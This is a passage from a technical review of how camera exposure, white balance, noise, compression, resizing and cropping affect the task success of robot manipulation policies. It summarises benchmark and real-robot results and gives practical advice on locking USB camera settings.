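The ranking compares unlike quantities, since no rule equates three stops of exposure with a given white-balance shift. At the harshest settings, exposure and noise reduced nearly every model's task success to almost zero. The order of the other factors varies by model. For π0, π0.5 and Qwen3-PI, two-bit images reduced success more than white-balance shifts did. Robot cameras normally deliver eight bits per channel, so the two-bit result matters little in practice.

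Qwen3-OFT is one of two models whose results are hard to explain by image quality alone. It scored 98% on LIBERO with seven-bit images and 17% with six-bit ones, although six-bit rounding changes a stored value by only about two levels out of 255. It also scored about 16% after one stop of brightening or darkening. When Liu and colleagues darkened the RAW-like values and then rescaled them, the model scored 97% after six stops of darkening but 16% after five, even though the five-stop images kept more detail.

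WM4A-Wan's success rate fell from 94% to 33% with seven-bit images and to below 1% at the mildest noise level. Yet it scored 76% under normal light in the paper's separate lighting benchmark, which uses the same noise formula. An unnoticed difference between test runs could explain such large differences in scores. Rerunning the neutral tone setting through the altered pipeline would have been a useful check, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

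These doubts also weaken the finding that world-action models are more fragile than VLAs. On LIBERO, the more credible evidence comes from WM4A-Cosmos. On RoboTwin, FastWAM beat Qwen3-OFT at almost every exposure setting and scored at least 92% in every white-balance direction, but it was clearly worse under noise, and with two-bit images in the Hard scenes.

### Pipeline changes and scene changes

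Other robustness tests mix changes to the pipeline with changes to the scene. Fei and colleagues varied the shadows and the intensity, direction and colour of the light in LIBERO. Moving a lamp brightens one side of a cup and darkens the other, an effect that no global exposure or white-balance setting can reproduce. Their noise test is closer to a pipeline change because it distorted finished images with effects such as jitter and blur, although a lens or motion can also cause blur.

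Across the ten models, the light test lowered task success by 6 to 72 points and the noise test lowered it by 10 to 70. Noise caused the larger drop in eight of the models.

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the LIBERO benchmark with standard image corruptions at severities from 1 to 5. The brightness, saturation, contrast, noise and JPEG corruptions imitate changes in the image pipeline, while fog, frost and snow imitate changes in the scene. The brightness test alters the finished image, so it resembles a camera driver's brightness control more than a longer exposure.

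At level 5, brightness, saturation and JPEG compression each lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and VLA-Adapter by about six points or less. Gaussian noise reduced them to 40%, 31% and 15%, respectively. The paper does not give pixel values for its levels, so they cannot be matched to the stops in Liu and colleagues' paper.

The table gives success rates in percent. The row above each group lists the strength of each change. The figures from Fu and colleagues are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

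| Model | Unaltered | Darker | Brighter or relit | Noise | Colour | Flatter contrast | Bit depth or JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, LIBERO | | 3 stops | 3 stops | 5 stops | white point 0.075 | c = 0.05 | 2 bits |
| π0 | 92 | 91 | 52 | 41 | 92 | 85 | 85 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 96 | 34 | 10 | 97 | 92 | 92 |
| Qwen3-PI | 98 | 84 | 14 | 28 | 97 | 22 | 82 |
| Qwen3-OFT | 98 | 17 | 24 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
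| WM4A-Cosmos | 91 | 81 | 1 | 0 | 49 | 1 | 17 |
| WM4A-Wan | 94 | 36 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Liu and colleagues, RoboTwin | | 3 stops | 3 stops | 5 stops | white point 0.075 | c = 0.05 | 2 bits |
| Qwen3-OFT, Easy | 89 | 88 | 11 | 84 | 89 | 58 | 71 |
| Qwen3-OFT, Hard | 91 | 81 | 44 | 24 | 90 | 35 | 70 |
| FastWAM, Easy | 95 | 92 | 21 | 40 | 95 | 63 | 70 |
| FastWAM, Hard | 95 | 94 | 63 | 2 | 94 | 49 | 48 |
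| Fu and colleagues, LIBERO | | | brightness, level 5 | Gaussian, level 5 | saturation, level 5 | level 5 | JPEG, level 5 |
| OpenVLA | 70 | | 48 | 0 | 49 | 8 | 28 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96 | | 93 | 40 | 92 | 56 | 91 |
| π0.5 | 97 | | 97 | 31 | 97 | 88 | 95 |
| VLA-Adapter | 96 | | 93 | 15 | 91 | 13 | 90 |
| Fei and colleagues, LIBERO | | | scene light, mixed | mixed distortions | | | |
| OpenVLA | 77 | | 4 | 19 | | | |
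| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | | 86 | 77 | | | |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist view | 95 | | 68 | 51 | | | |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 98 | | 92 | 76 | | | |
| π0 | 94 | | 80 | 79 | | | |
| π0-fast | 86 | | 73 | 76 | | | |
| Nora | 88 | | 31 | 18 | | | |
| WorldVLA | 79 | | 29 | 12 | | | |
| UniVLA | 95 | | 59 | 25 | | | |
| RIPT-VLA | 98 | | 88 | 74 | | | |

Noise may do more harm on real robots than in simulation. Fu and colleagues also added Gaussian noise at levels 2 to 4 to the live images of a two-armed robot. π0.5's success rate averaged 82.5% over four tasks with clean images and fell by about 62 percentage points with noise. In simulation it had fallen by about 1 point at level 3 and 11 at level 4. The comparison is rough because the real tests used different tasks and only ten trials per task and setting.

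### Why some models cope better

The clearest evidence concerns wrist cameras. Fei and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had no wrist view. In the light test, success fell 11 points with the wrist view and 27 without it. In the noise test, it fell 20 points with the wrist view and 44 without it. When the team blacked out only the third-person camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. When it blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero.

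The blackout test shows that the wrist view holds useful information. Fei and colleagues infer that wrist images also change less when the light changes, but the test does not show this. On Cowling's real robot, the light fell by almost the same factor at both cameras, and the wrist image darkened more. A second view might also help simply by giving the policy another source of information.

OpenVLA scored 4% in the light test, while the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 68%. Both start from the same pretrained model and use only a third-person view, which suggests that the gap comes from the fine-tuning method rather than from pretraining or a wrist view.

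The evidence on whether varied training scenes improve robustness is mixed. Training OpenVLA-OFT on all four LIBERO suites together reduced its drop in success in the light test from 11 points to 6, but barely changed its drop under noise. On RoboTwin, Liu and colleagues credit fine-tuning on varied scenes with a moderate gain in robustness. The Hard results are better than the Easy ones for brightening but worse for severe darkening. At two stops brighter, Qwen3-OFT scored 83% in Hard scenes and 37% in Easy ones. At five stops darker, it scored 7% in Hard scenes and 72% in Easy ones. This pattern could arise because the Hard scenes were darker to begin with, even if the policy's robustness did not differ.

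Liu and colleagues attribute the colour tolerance of π0, π0.5 and Qwen3-PI to image augmentation, which randomly changes the images used in training. This is plausible, but they did not train the same model with and without augmentation. Fei and colleagues similarly attribute the robustness of π0 and π0-fast to diverse training data, but in their lighting test both models lost slightly more task success than OpenVLA-OFT.

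Fu and colleagues measured how much corrupted images altered the features at each stage of the models and found substantial degradation in the projector, the small network that passes image features to the language model. A model with a redesigned projector was more robust to most corruptions, which supports their explanation more strongly than comparing unrelated models would.

For world-action models, Liu and colleagues suggest that altered images fall outside the distribution the video network learned. That would fit WM4A-Cosmos's colour results, but white-balance shifts barely affected FastWAM, even in RoboTwin's Easy scenes.

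## Do robots do better with locked or automatic camera settings?

Neither mode has a clear advantage in the experiments so far. The most direct comparison tested policies trained for locked settings, which keep exposure, white balance and similar controls fixed. These policies succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts with locked settings and 18 of 60 in automatic mode, a gap that chance could easily produce. In another experiment, success barely changed when the room light fell more than tenfold, but no policy ran with locked settings for comparison. The better choice depends mainly on how much the light varies and which mode the camera was in during the demonstrations.

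### What locking gains and costs

With locked settings, the same scene under the same light gives the same pixels, apart from noise and lamp flicker. The camera does not brighten the table when a dark arm enters the frame, or shift the table's color when a red block does. This makes tests easier to repeat and faults easier to trace. If today's picture of the empty table differs from last month's, engineers can rule out automatic adjustment as the cause.

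The drawback of locking a camera's settings is that every change in room light reaches the policy. Small changes hardly matter. During one morning of Cowling's experiment, the light on the workspace ranged from 477 to 556 lux, which would change a locked camera's image by only 0.2 stops. But with the lamps off and the windows screened, the light averaged 45 lux, about 3.5 stops below the brighter session.

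Automatic exposure also introduces errors. In the earlier example, it brightened the table by 0.6 stops, a factor of about 1.5, when a dark arm came into view. If that is typical, locked exposure keeps the image closer to its training brightness as long as the room light stays within a factor of about 1.5 of its training level, and automatic exposure does better beyond that. The arm's effect matters less if the camera was also in automatic mode during the demonstrations, because the training images already show the table brightening as the arm arrives. Automatic exposure then causes an error only when something new, such as a dark tray, changes the average brightness of the scene.

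Policies also differ in how much error they tolerate. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, one stop of brightening barely affected some models but lowered others' scores by more than 20 points.

A locked exposure is riskier when the room gets brighter than when it gets darker. If a team locks the exposure in Cowling's dim room and then turns the lamps on, the light at the front camera rises by a factor of 10.7. At a gamma of 2.2, every pixel with a stored value above about 87 then becomes pure white. The front image had a mean luma of 156 and a standard deviation of 25, so almost all of it would be lost. If the team locks the exposure in the bright room and turns the lamps off, the mean luma falls from 161 to about 55, but most of the detail survives. A team that expects the light to vary should therefore choose its locked exposure under the brightest light it expects.

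### Four policies in a dimmed room

Cowling trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux. The robot, a low-cost SO-101 arm, had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. SmolVLA and π0.5 are VLAs. The other two policies were ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, and Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones.

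Each policy made ten attempts at an average of 519 lux and, the next day, ten at 45 lux, with the ball starting in the same ten places. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Policy | 519 lux | 45 lux | Interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5/10 | 4/10 | −45 to +29 |
| SmolVLA | 2/10 | 1/10 | −42 to +24 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6/10 | 7/10 | −28 to +45 |
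| π0.5 | 7/10 | 7/10 | −36 to +36 |
| All four | 20/40 | 19/40 | −23 to +19 |

The overall change was −2.5 points, with a wide interval. Cowling estimates a 19% probability that the true average drop is at least 10 points, and about a 2% probability that it is at least 20. SmolVLA succeeded only twice in the brighter session, so it could not have shown a large drop.

Results from a set of ten attempts can be noisy. Because of an operator error, Cowling ran Diffusion Policy's dim-light set twice, ten minutes apart. The policy succeeded seven times in each run, but the two runs had the same outcome at only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as expected by chance.

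Mean luma fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. The policies never received very dark images, so the result does not show that they tolerate such images.

The experiment also doesn't show that automatic exposure prevented any failures, because it had no locked-exposure control. With exposure locked at the brighter session's setting, both cameras' mean luma would have fallen to about 55 in the dim room, and some of the policies might still have worked. π0.5 tolerated a similar darkening in Liu and colleagues' simulations, though these lacked the extra noise of a real camera in dim light.

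The brighter session also didn't fully match the training conditions. Its front images were warmer than the training images, and its wrist images had less contrast, with a luma standard deviation of 34 against 40 in training. Both sessions may therefore have scored lower than the policies would under their exact training conditions. The light in the dim session also differed in direction and colour, and the one person who scored the attempts knew which session was which.

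In the dim session, attempts with brighter front-camera images succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.40. Cowling attributes this to where the arm and ball went, which also affects the brightness averages, rather than to brightness itself.

### The same policies in both modes

The *LEGS* team compared locked and automatic camera settings on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a RealSense camera in its head. The robot had to walk to a table, pick up an orange, turn, walk to a lower table, squat and put the orange on a plate. The team trained three models on simulated images matched to the colours of the locked camera, which used an exposure of 10 milliseconds and a white balance of 3000 kelvin. They then ran the same models with the camera in automatic mode.

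The table gives successes out of 20 attempts for versions trained on 200 and on 50 simulated demonstrations.

| Model | 200 demos, locked | 200 demos, automatic | 50 demos, locked | 50 demos, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ0 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| π0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Total out of 60 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 14 |

Automatic mode did not do better than locked mode in any of the six comparisons. For the 200-demonstration versions, locked mode did 8 points better (p = 0.41). A simple 95% interval runs from about 9 points in favour of automatic mode to 25 in favour of locked mode.

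The timing of the trials also weakens the case for locking. The first ten locked attempts in each cell came from an earlier experiment. For the 200-demonstration versions, those early attempts succeeded 13 times out of 30 (43%). The later locked attempts succeeded 10 times out of 30 (33%), almost the same as the 30% rate in automatic mode. The later attempts are the fairer comparison if the team ran them alongside the automatic ones.

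Even a clear win for locked mode would not have shown that locked settings are better in general, because the training images matched the locked camera. The experiment did not test the reverse case, a policy trained on automatic images and run with locked settings. *LEGS* warns that turning off the automatic loops leaves the policy sensitive to lighting that was not present when the team scanned the room, but the experiment did not measure that sensitivity because it did not deliberately vary the room light.

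Cowling tested automatic settings in bright and dim light, and *LEGS* tested both modes without changing the light. Neither tested locked settings after a large change in light, which is when the two modes should differ most.

### Why simulated lighting tests can show larger losses

Simulated lighting tests often show larger losses than tests on real robots. In Fei and colleagues' simulated test, changing the lighting lowered success by 6 to 72 points, depending on the model. Cowling notes that lighting was also among the most harmful changes in THE COLOSSEUM, another simulated benchmark.

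An earlier real-robot study, *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023), found a much smaller effect. It tested a policy trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations. Bright LED lamps with coloured filters changed the colour of the workspace and added shadows. Success in picking up objects fell from 91.7% to 83.3%, equivalent to two more failures in 24 attempts. A new table texture reduced it to 52.8% and a new camera angle to 45.8%.

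Automatic exposure probably explains part of the difference. When a simulated lamp dims, the rendered image usually dims by the same factor, as it would with a locked camera. If the light falls by a factor of 11.5, a grey patch with a stored value of 117 drops to about 39. A real camera in automatic mode brings the patch back towards 117 if it has enough exposure time and gain left, though the image may be noisier. In simulation, Liu and colleagues' brightness correction had a similar effect and prevented most of π0.5's failures on very dark images.

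Training also matters. Xie and colleagues also built a simulated benchmark in which the lighting varied during training, and lighting was again one of the easier changes. As the number of training environments rose from 5 to 100, the largest loss from any change they tested fell from about 40 points to less than 10. Their real-robot policy had also trained on images with random changes in brightness and colour, so its small loss under the coloured lamps could come from training, the camera or both.

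Automatic exposure would not prevent all of the simulated losses, because Fei and colleagues also changed the light's direction and shadows. Cowling found a small change but did not test hard shadows or glare, so that result does not contradict losses from those effects. Running the same simulated lighting test with and without automatic exposure would show how much of the loss it can prevent.

### How teams keep exposure consistent

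Some teams control the light instead of the camera. NVIDIA's *Building the Workspace*, part of a course on the SO-101 arm, has students build a white foam-board box about 76 cm wide and 51 cm deep, with a diffuse, dimmable LED lamp. One reason it gives is that consumer webcams have auto-exposure and limited dynamic range.

Automatic exposure has less to correct under steady light, although the arm and objects in view can still affect it. A team that also locks the camera settings has to keep the lamp at one brightness. NVIDIA recommends running the lamp at roughly 50% to 100%. If the lamp's output is proportional to its setting, going from 50% to 100% would double the light, which could change the image by a full stop.

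Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025), a guide to recording demonstrations, recommends consistent exposure, sharp focus and neutral, stable lighting. It does not specify a camera mode, and "consistent exposure" could mean either a constant setting or a constant average brightness.

Other teams accept changing light. In *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, Plappert (2026) describes an arm without an enclosure, where the lighting, background and camera positions change over time. Plappert accepts messier data because useful robots will have to work in such conditions. Teams that use fixed settings may have to retune them in each new place. Bit-Bots' *Camera Settings*, written for a robot football team, tells users to adjust the camera when the lighting is different, for example at an exhibition.

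Neither locked nor automatic exposure works well in scenes with very high contrast. In an example from Basler's *Tuning of camera images*, automatic exposure made the picture too dark because of a reflection, and a longer manual exposure turned some objects completely white. High dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which combines several exposures, captured the whole scene. Basler recommends automatic exposure when movement or limited time rules out HDR.

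### How to lock a USB camera

A team can choose the locked values by setting up a typical scene, letting the automatic loops settle and reading the values they reach. It can then turn the loops off and enter those values by hand. Turning the loops off first matters because drivers may ignore manual values while the matching automatic mode is on. The University of Melbourne's *USB Camera Settings*, a guide for a robotics course, says that changing the focus during autofocus returns an error. Its sample camera listing marks the manual exposure and white-balance values as "inactive" because both loops are on.

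The table covers the main controls on a Linux USB camera.

| Control | How to lock it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Set the mode to 1, then enter a time | 1 means manual, although the control is called "auto" |
| Gain | Enter a fixed value | The scale varies between cameras |
| White balance | Set automatic mode to 0, then enter a colour temperature | 1 means automatic here |
| Focus | Set autofocus to 0, then enter a position | The wrist and front cameras may need different values |
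| Flicker filter, backlight compensation | Use the values from the demonstrations | The current value may differ from the default |
| Sharpness, gamma, contrast, saturation | Use the values from the demonstrations | The camera may keep values from an earlier program |

The exposure codes are easy to misread. TechOverflow's *How to set V4L2 exposure to manual mode in OpenCV & Python* (2022) lists 1 as manual mode and 3 as aperture priority, in which the camera chooses the exposure time. It also recommends checking the codes on the camera in use.

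Confusing the units of exposure time can cause larger errors. Linux counts exposure time in tenths of a millisecond, so the 10-millisecond exposure in *LEGS* would be entered as 100. Entering 10 would give a 1-millisecond exposure and an image 3.3 stops too dark. To avoid flicker, the exposure should last a whole number of lamp pulses.

The Melbourne listing resembles the settings that Cowling found. Dynamic frame rate is on, although it is off by default. The flicker filter is set to 2, the Linux code for 60 Hz, but Australia's mains supply is 50 Hz. Dynamic frame rate works only with automatic exposure, so it has no effect when the exposure is locked.

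LeRobot users may have to set exposure and white balance separately, because the base camera configuration in Hugging Face's *Cameras* has fields for frame rate, width and height but not for these controls. The University of Melbourne advises setting them in the program that reads the images, since settings made on the command line may not last once another program opens the camera.

### Why a lock may not hold

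The University of Melbourne warns that camera settings may return to their defaults when someone reconnects the camera or restarts the computer. But FIRST's *Evaluating Your Webcam*, a guide for student robotics teams, warns that some webcams keep their exposure or focus mode even when unplugged. A program written to rely on either behaviour can start with the wrong settings.

A contributor to the OpenCV forum thread *Relation of parameters such as CAP_PROP_EXPOSRE and CAP_PROP_BRIGHTNESS* recommends recording every setting that might affect the image and applying all of them each time the camera opens. This includes settings left at their defaults, because the contributor had seen cameras start with non-default values.

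A program can also fail to change a setting at all. In *Exposure setting issue with OpenCV in Python (microscope Dino Lite)*, a user tried four values for the automatic-exposure control and several exposure times, but the image did not change and the exposure always read back as −1. FIRST notes that some webcams accept and confirm modes they do not support, so a normal reading does not prove that the setting changed. FIRST also describes a Logitech C270 that accepts exposure values up to 1000, but its picture brightens only up to 655 and turns dark at 656.

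The image itself is a better check of whether automatic settings are still on. In *Setting D405 Camera Exposure in Python* (Kvuong), a user describes a camera whose image changes brightness when a sheet of paper fills much of the view. The same effect can serve as a test. If a white sheet enters one side of the frame and the table on the other side darkens, automatic exposure is probably still on. If a bright red sheet changes the table's tint, automatic white balance is probably on.

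The software between the camera and the policy can also override a lock. In *ZedX not auto adjusting?*, benijohn describes stereo cameras on a vehicle that streamed images to another computer through ROS, a common robotics framework. The configuration file turned on automatic exposure and white balance, but the images became very dark or washed out when the vehicle moved between indoors and outdoors. Exposure adjusted correctly with ROS 2 but not with the older ROS 1. According to a support reply, the ROS 2 software overwrites any settings made when the camera was opened with those in its own configuration file. A team could therefore lock the exposure in one program and lose the lock when another program starts.

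Code written for one camera may not work on another from the same maker. According to a reply to Kvuong, white balance is an option of the dedicated colour sensor on RealSense cameras. The D405 has no such sensor and makes its colour image from the depth sensor. Some developers therefore specify a camera along with their policy. In *YAM Duster-in-Box*, Dimios45 tells users to select the RealSense camera type so that the colour processing matches training.

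### When to use each mode

If the camera was in automatic mode during the demonstrations, leaving it there is usually safer than locking the settings. The exposure probably varied between and within those recordings, so there may be no single exposure value that matches the training data. Cowling advises against changing any camera setting between recording and testing, even to correct a mistake such as the wrong flicker setting. Such a correction would itself cause a distribution shift between the training and test images.

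Locked settings suit a robot that works under steady lamps with little daylight, if the team uses the same values for demonstrations and deployment. They also suit training in simulation that depends on a fixed colour match, as in *LEGS*. To test how well a policy itself handles changes in light, Cowling recommends locking the exposure at its training value, because automatic exposure would hide much of the change.

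Automatic exposure suits a room with large windows, ideally with demonstrations recorded at several times of day. A possible compromise is to let the exposure settle before each session, with the table clear and the arm in a fixed position, and then lock it. The exposure would then adjust to the daylight between sessions but would not react to the arm. The Linux kernel's camera controls include a lock that can hold exposure, white balance or focus separately at its current value. Neither Cowling nor *LEGS* tested this approach, and it would not help if clouds changed the light during a session.

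Exposure and white balance can be in different modes. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 tolerated white-balance shifts far better than large exposure errors. For policies like it, locking white balance and leaving exposure automatic would stop coloured objects from tinting the image while still letting the camera adapt to a darker room. WM4A-Cosmos was much more sensitive to colour, so a similar policy would need steady lighting for locked white balance to be safe.

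## How much do resolution, compression and resizing matter?

In experiments so far, mild compression has reduced policy performance only slightly, whether it affected the training images or only the live ones. Very heavy compression can make a policy fail most of the time. Researchers have tested how cropping and resizing errors affect policies less often. These errors can move or stretch objects within the image, so they could cause a missed grasp more directly than a slight loss of detail would.

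### What compression does to the pixels

JPEG converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It then cuts each channel into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from smooth gradients to fine stripes. Most of the loss comes from rounding. JPEG stores each pattern's strength c as round(c/Δ), where Δ is the step size for that pattern, and the decoder multiplies the stored number by Δ. With a step of 10, a strength of 34 comes back as 30 and a strength of 4 comes back as 0. Fine patterns usually have larger steps, and all the steps grow as the quality setting falls. Fine texture therefore disappears first, and faint ripples appear beside sharp edges.

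Video codecs round in a similar way, but they first predict each frame from other frames and store only the difference. The errors in one frame can therefore depend on earlier frames.

Many formats also store colour at half the resolution in each direction. In NV12, which *SysNoise* says many hardware decoders use, each pixel keeps its own 8-bit brightness and every four pixels share two 8-bit colour values, for an average of 12 bits per pixel. Suppose four pixels that share colour values are one pure red, (255, 0, 0), and three grey, (128, 128, 128). If the encoder averages the colour values, the red pixel decodes to about (121, 57, 57) and the grey ones to about (173, 109, 109). A large red object would change only along its outline, but a thin red wire would lose much of its colour and tint the table beside it.

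Decoders add smaller differences. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) lists the formulas that two Python libraries use to recover red from the colour channels. PIL multiplies by 1.402 and OpenCV by 1.403. This difference changes the red value by at most 0.13 before rounding, so it alone can shift a pixel by at most one level out of 255. The faster transforms that some decoders use can cause larger shifts.

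### How two resizing methods give different pixels

Suppose two dark cables, each one pixel wide in the camera image, cross a light table. The robot's program has to shrink the patch that shows them from three rows and six columns to two pixels.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| 200 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
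| 200 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 20 |

Three common methods give three different answers.

| Method | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, no antialiasing | 20 | 200 |
| Bilinear with antialiasing | 132.5 | 155 |
| Area averaging | 140 | 140 |

Plain bilinear interpolation blends the old pixels closest to the centre of each new pixel. In this patch, the centres fall exactly on columns 2 and 5, so only those columns affect the result. One cable becomes a solid dark pixel and the other disappears. Area averaging takes the mean of all nine old pixels that each new pixel covers. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, this acts as an antialiasing filter. Antialiased bilinear interpolation also uses a wider neighbourhood but gives more weight to pixels near the centre.

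If the whole scene moves one pixel to the right, plain bilinear resizing gives 200 for both pixels and the first cable vanishes too. As a wrist camera moves, thin objects could flicker in and out of the policy's input.

Pillow, the current version of PIL, widens its bilinear filter when it shrinks an image, but OpenCV's bilinear mode does not. *SysNoise* measured the effect on ResNet-50, an image classifier. The model was trained with Pillow's bilinear method and was 76.6% accurate when tested with the same method, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method and 72.2% with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method, which copies a single pixel.

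Across the study's classifiers, the worst JPEG decoder for each model lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points. The worst resizing method lowered it by 0.7 to 9.3 points, with the largest loss in a tiny network designed for microcontrollers. Larger models in the same family usually lost less. Changing the decoder barely affected object detectors' scores, but changing the resizing method lowered them by up to 3.2 points.

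Training on a random mix of resizing methods worked well as a remedy. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods tested. Ordinary image augmentation was less reliable and made the losses from resizing worse.

These results give only a rough guide to robots, because a policy's small errors can grow or fade as it moves.

### Crops, padding and channel order

A missing crop moves objects in the image, while compression and interpolation change pixel values but leave objects roughly in place. Hugging Face's copy of *openvla_utils.py*, which is part of the code that runs the VLA OpenVLA, can crop the image with a scale of 0.9 and enlarge the result to the original size. The crop keeps 90% of the area, or 94.9% of each side, so the enlargement magnifies everything by 5.4%.

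Cropping and resizing moves an object 100 pixels from the centre of a 224-pixel image out to 105.4 pixels. If the image spans 400 mm, that shift is about 10 mm on the table. If a policy is trained on cropped images and then run without the crop, every object appears too close to the centre, and the robot might reach short. A wrist camera could help correct the error as the gripper approaches, but only if the policy relies on that view.

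Inconsistent padding can cause a larger distortion. A 640-by-480-pixel camera frame doesn't fit a square input. The resizing function in Hugging Face's *image tools*, copied from code written for π0, keeps the proportions and fills the remaining space with black. For a 224-pixel input, the picture shrinks to 224 by 168 pixels, with 28 black rows above and below. If another program stretches the frame to fill the square instead, objects become a third taller, and an object 60 pixels above the centre moves to 80 pixels above it.

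Swapping the red and blue channels leaves shapes and grey surfaces unchanged. Li and colleagues explain that OpenCV decodes images in blue-green-red order by default, while TensorFlow and PyTorch models usually expect red-green-blue. They call the result a silent error because the program runs normally but makes some wrong predictions.

None of the policy experiments described so far included a channel swap. A benchmark could easily miss one, because three VLAs tolerated large colour changes well in LIBERO. Cowling's task would also be a weak test, since the green ball stays green after the swap and the red balls, which the robot must avoid, turn blue. A task that requires sorting red blocks from blue ones would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

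### Does compressed training data harm a policy?

Compression can cause two problems. It may remove information the policy needs from the training images, or it may make the training images differ from the live images even though both contain enough information. LeRobot saves demonstrations as video by default, which can cause both problems at once.

In *V-CAGE*, Liu, Wang and Ye (2026) tested compressed training data in simulation. They looked for the strongest compression with HEVC, a common video codec, that a viewer would barely notice. They compared about eight frames per video, mostly from moments when the gripper opened or closed or the arm moved fast. The chosen setting shrank the files by about 93%.

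The team then trained π0.5 on the original and on the compressed versions of 100 demonstrations per task, and ran 100 trials of each.

| Task | Original data | Compressed data |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh and scan a product, hand over a payment code | 54% | 52% |
| Put bread items in a box | 54% | 50% |
| Pack pens and an eraser | 100% | 100% |
| Put two objects in separate drawers | 25% | 28% |
| All four | 58.3% | 57.5% |

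A simple 95% interval for the overall difference runs from about 6.5 points worse with compression to 5 points better. A large loss is therefore unlikely, though a different training run could shift the numbers further. The paper does not report whether the test images were also compressed. If they were not, the result also suggests that a mismatch this small between training and test images is harmless.

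Real recordings may be harder to compress than simulated frames, which have no sensor noise. A codec has to either use data to encode the noise in real footage or smooth it away, along with some of the texture.

### What happens if only the live images are compressed?

*Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested the mismatch more directly by inserting a codec between the simulated cameras and the policy, without changing any policy's weights. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38.7% of rollouts with JPEG images at 1.08 bits per pixel, and in about 41% in a separate test with uncompressed images, which take 24 bits per pixel. JPEG reduced the data by a factor of 22, and the success rate was about two points lower. With 24 tasks and 50 rollouts of each, chance could explain a gap that small.

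Much heavier compression sharply reduced success. With the team's own neural codec, SPARC, the policy succeeded 61% of the time at 0.08 bits per pixel, 57% at 0.053 and only 14% at 0.015. The first two figures are higher than the score for uncompressed images, but this doesn't show that losing data helps, because the team trained SPARC's decoder to reduce the policy's action errors, which also adapted the images to the policy.

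Where a codec loses detail also matters. When Kim and colleagues covered the 30% of the image to which SPARC gave the most data, the success rate with otherwise uncompressed frames fell from 41% to 2%, compared with about 35% when they covered a random 30%. SPARC's images also scored worse than those of an earlier learned codec on three standard measures of image quality, yet they led to more successful rollouts. Overall image quality may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a compression setting.

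The effect of compression also depends on the policy. At the harshest level of Fu and colleagues' JPEG test, OpenVLA's task success fell far more than that of the other three VLAs. The harshest JPEG level in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, is a quality setting of 7. Kim and colleagues report that ROS 2 uses 95 by default.

Reducing compression can make images arrive too late, because larger files take longer to send. In a calculation by the same team, a 256-pixel JPEG at quality 95 took 446 milliseconds to cross a link of 500 kilobits per second, but the robot needed a new image every 333 milliseconds.

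### Why a small change in actions does not guarantee success

Rollouts are slow, so it is tempting to measure compression by how much it changes the policy's predicted actions. Lu (2026), in *Kinematic Hypothesis Context*, did this for a codec that uses the robot's joint readings to predict how the view will change. The test gives a frozen policy the original and the compressed version of the same recorded images and compares the outputs:

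D = (1/56) · Σ |a(compressed) − a(original)|

The sum covers eight future steps with seven numbers each, such as movements and the gripper command.

Which codec looked better depended on the measure. Lu's codec needed 16% more data than VTM, the reference software for the VVC video standard, to reach the same pixel accuracy, but 5% less to match VTM on predicted actions. A pixel average counts an error on a distant wall as much as one beside the gripper, but the policy may respond only to the error beside the gripper.

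Even so, D leaves out much of what determines whether a task succeeds. The images come from recorded demonstrations, so a wrong prediction never moves the robot or changes the next image. A deviation in open space counts as much as the same deviation just before a grasp, where it might knock the object over. D also doesn't depend on whether the action arrives in time.

In Lu's 48,000 closed-loop rollouts, a model that used action changes to predict success at three data rates was wrong by 19.7 percentage points on average. Using pixel accuracy instead gave an average error of 18.0 points, so action changes were no better a guide. In rollouts that also included realistic delays for sending and processing each image, every ordinary configuration solved fewer than 2% of tasks, compared with 49% to 89% for the same three codecs at the same data rates without the delays.

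Lu's rollouts also compared 256-pixel images with less compressed 128-pixel images, both at about 6 kilobits per second for two cameras. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 73% of rollouts with the larger images and 62% with the smaller ones. With a codec that did not use the joint readings, it succeeded in 49% and 36%. If the view is 400 mm wide, a pixel covers 1.6 mm at the higher resolution and 3.1 mm at the lower one, which may be too coarse for some grasps.

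This budget allows only about 150 bytes per image, roughly a hundredth the size of a quality-95 JPEG. The result does not show how much resolution matters when a camera is connected by an ordinary USB cable.

### Testing JPEG, image size and crop together

*Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026) varied eight settings at once in LIBERO. Three concern the image: JPEG compression at quality 95, rendering at 360 pixels, and a central crop of 0.9. The other five are the number of predicted actions the robot executes between observations, the number of steps the model takes to generate an action, numerical precision, the form of the gripper command, and noise in the robot's state readings.

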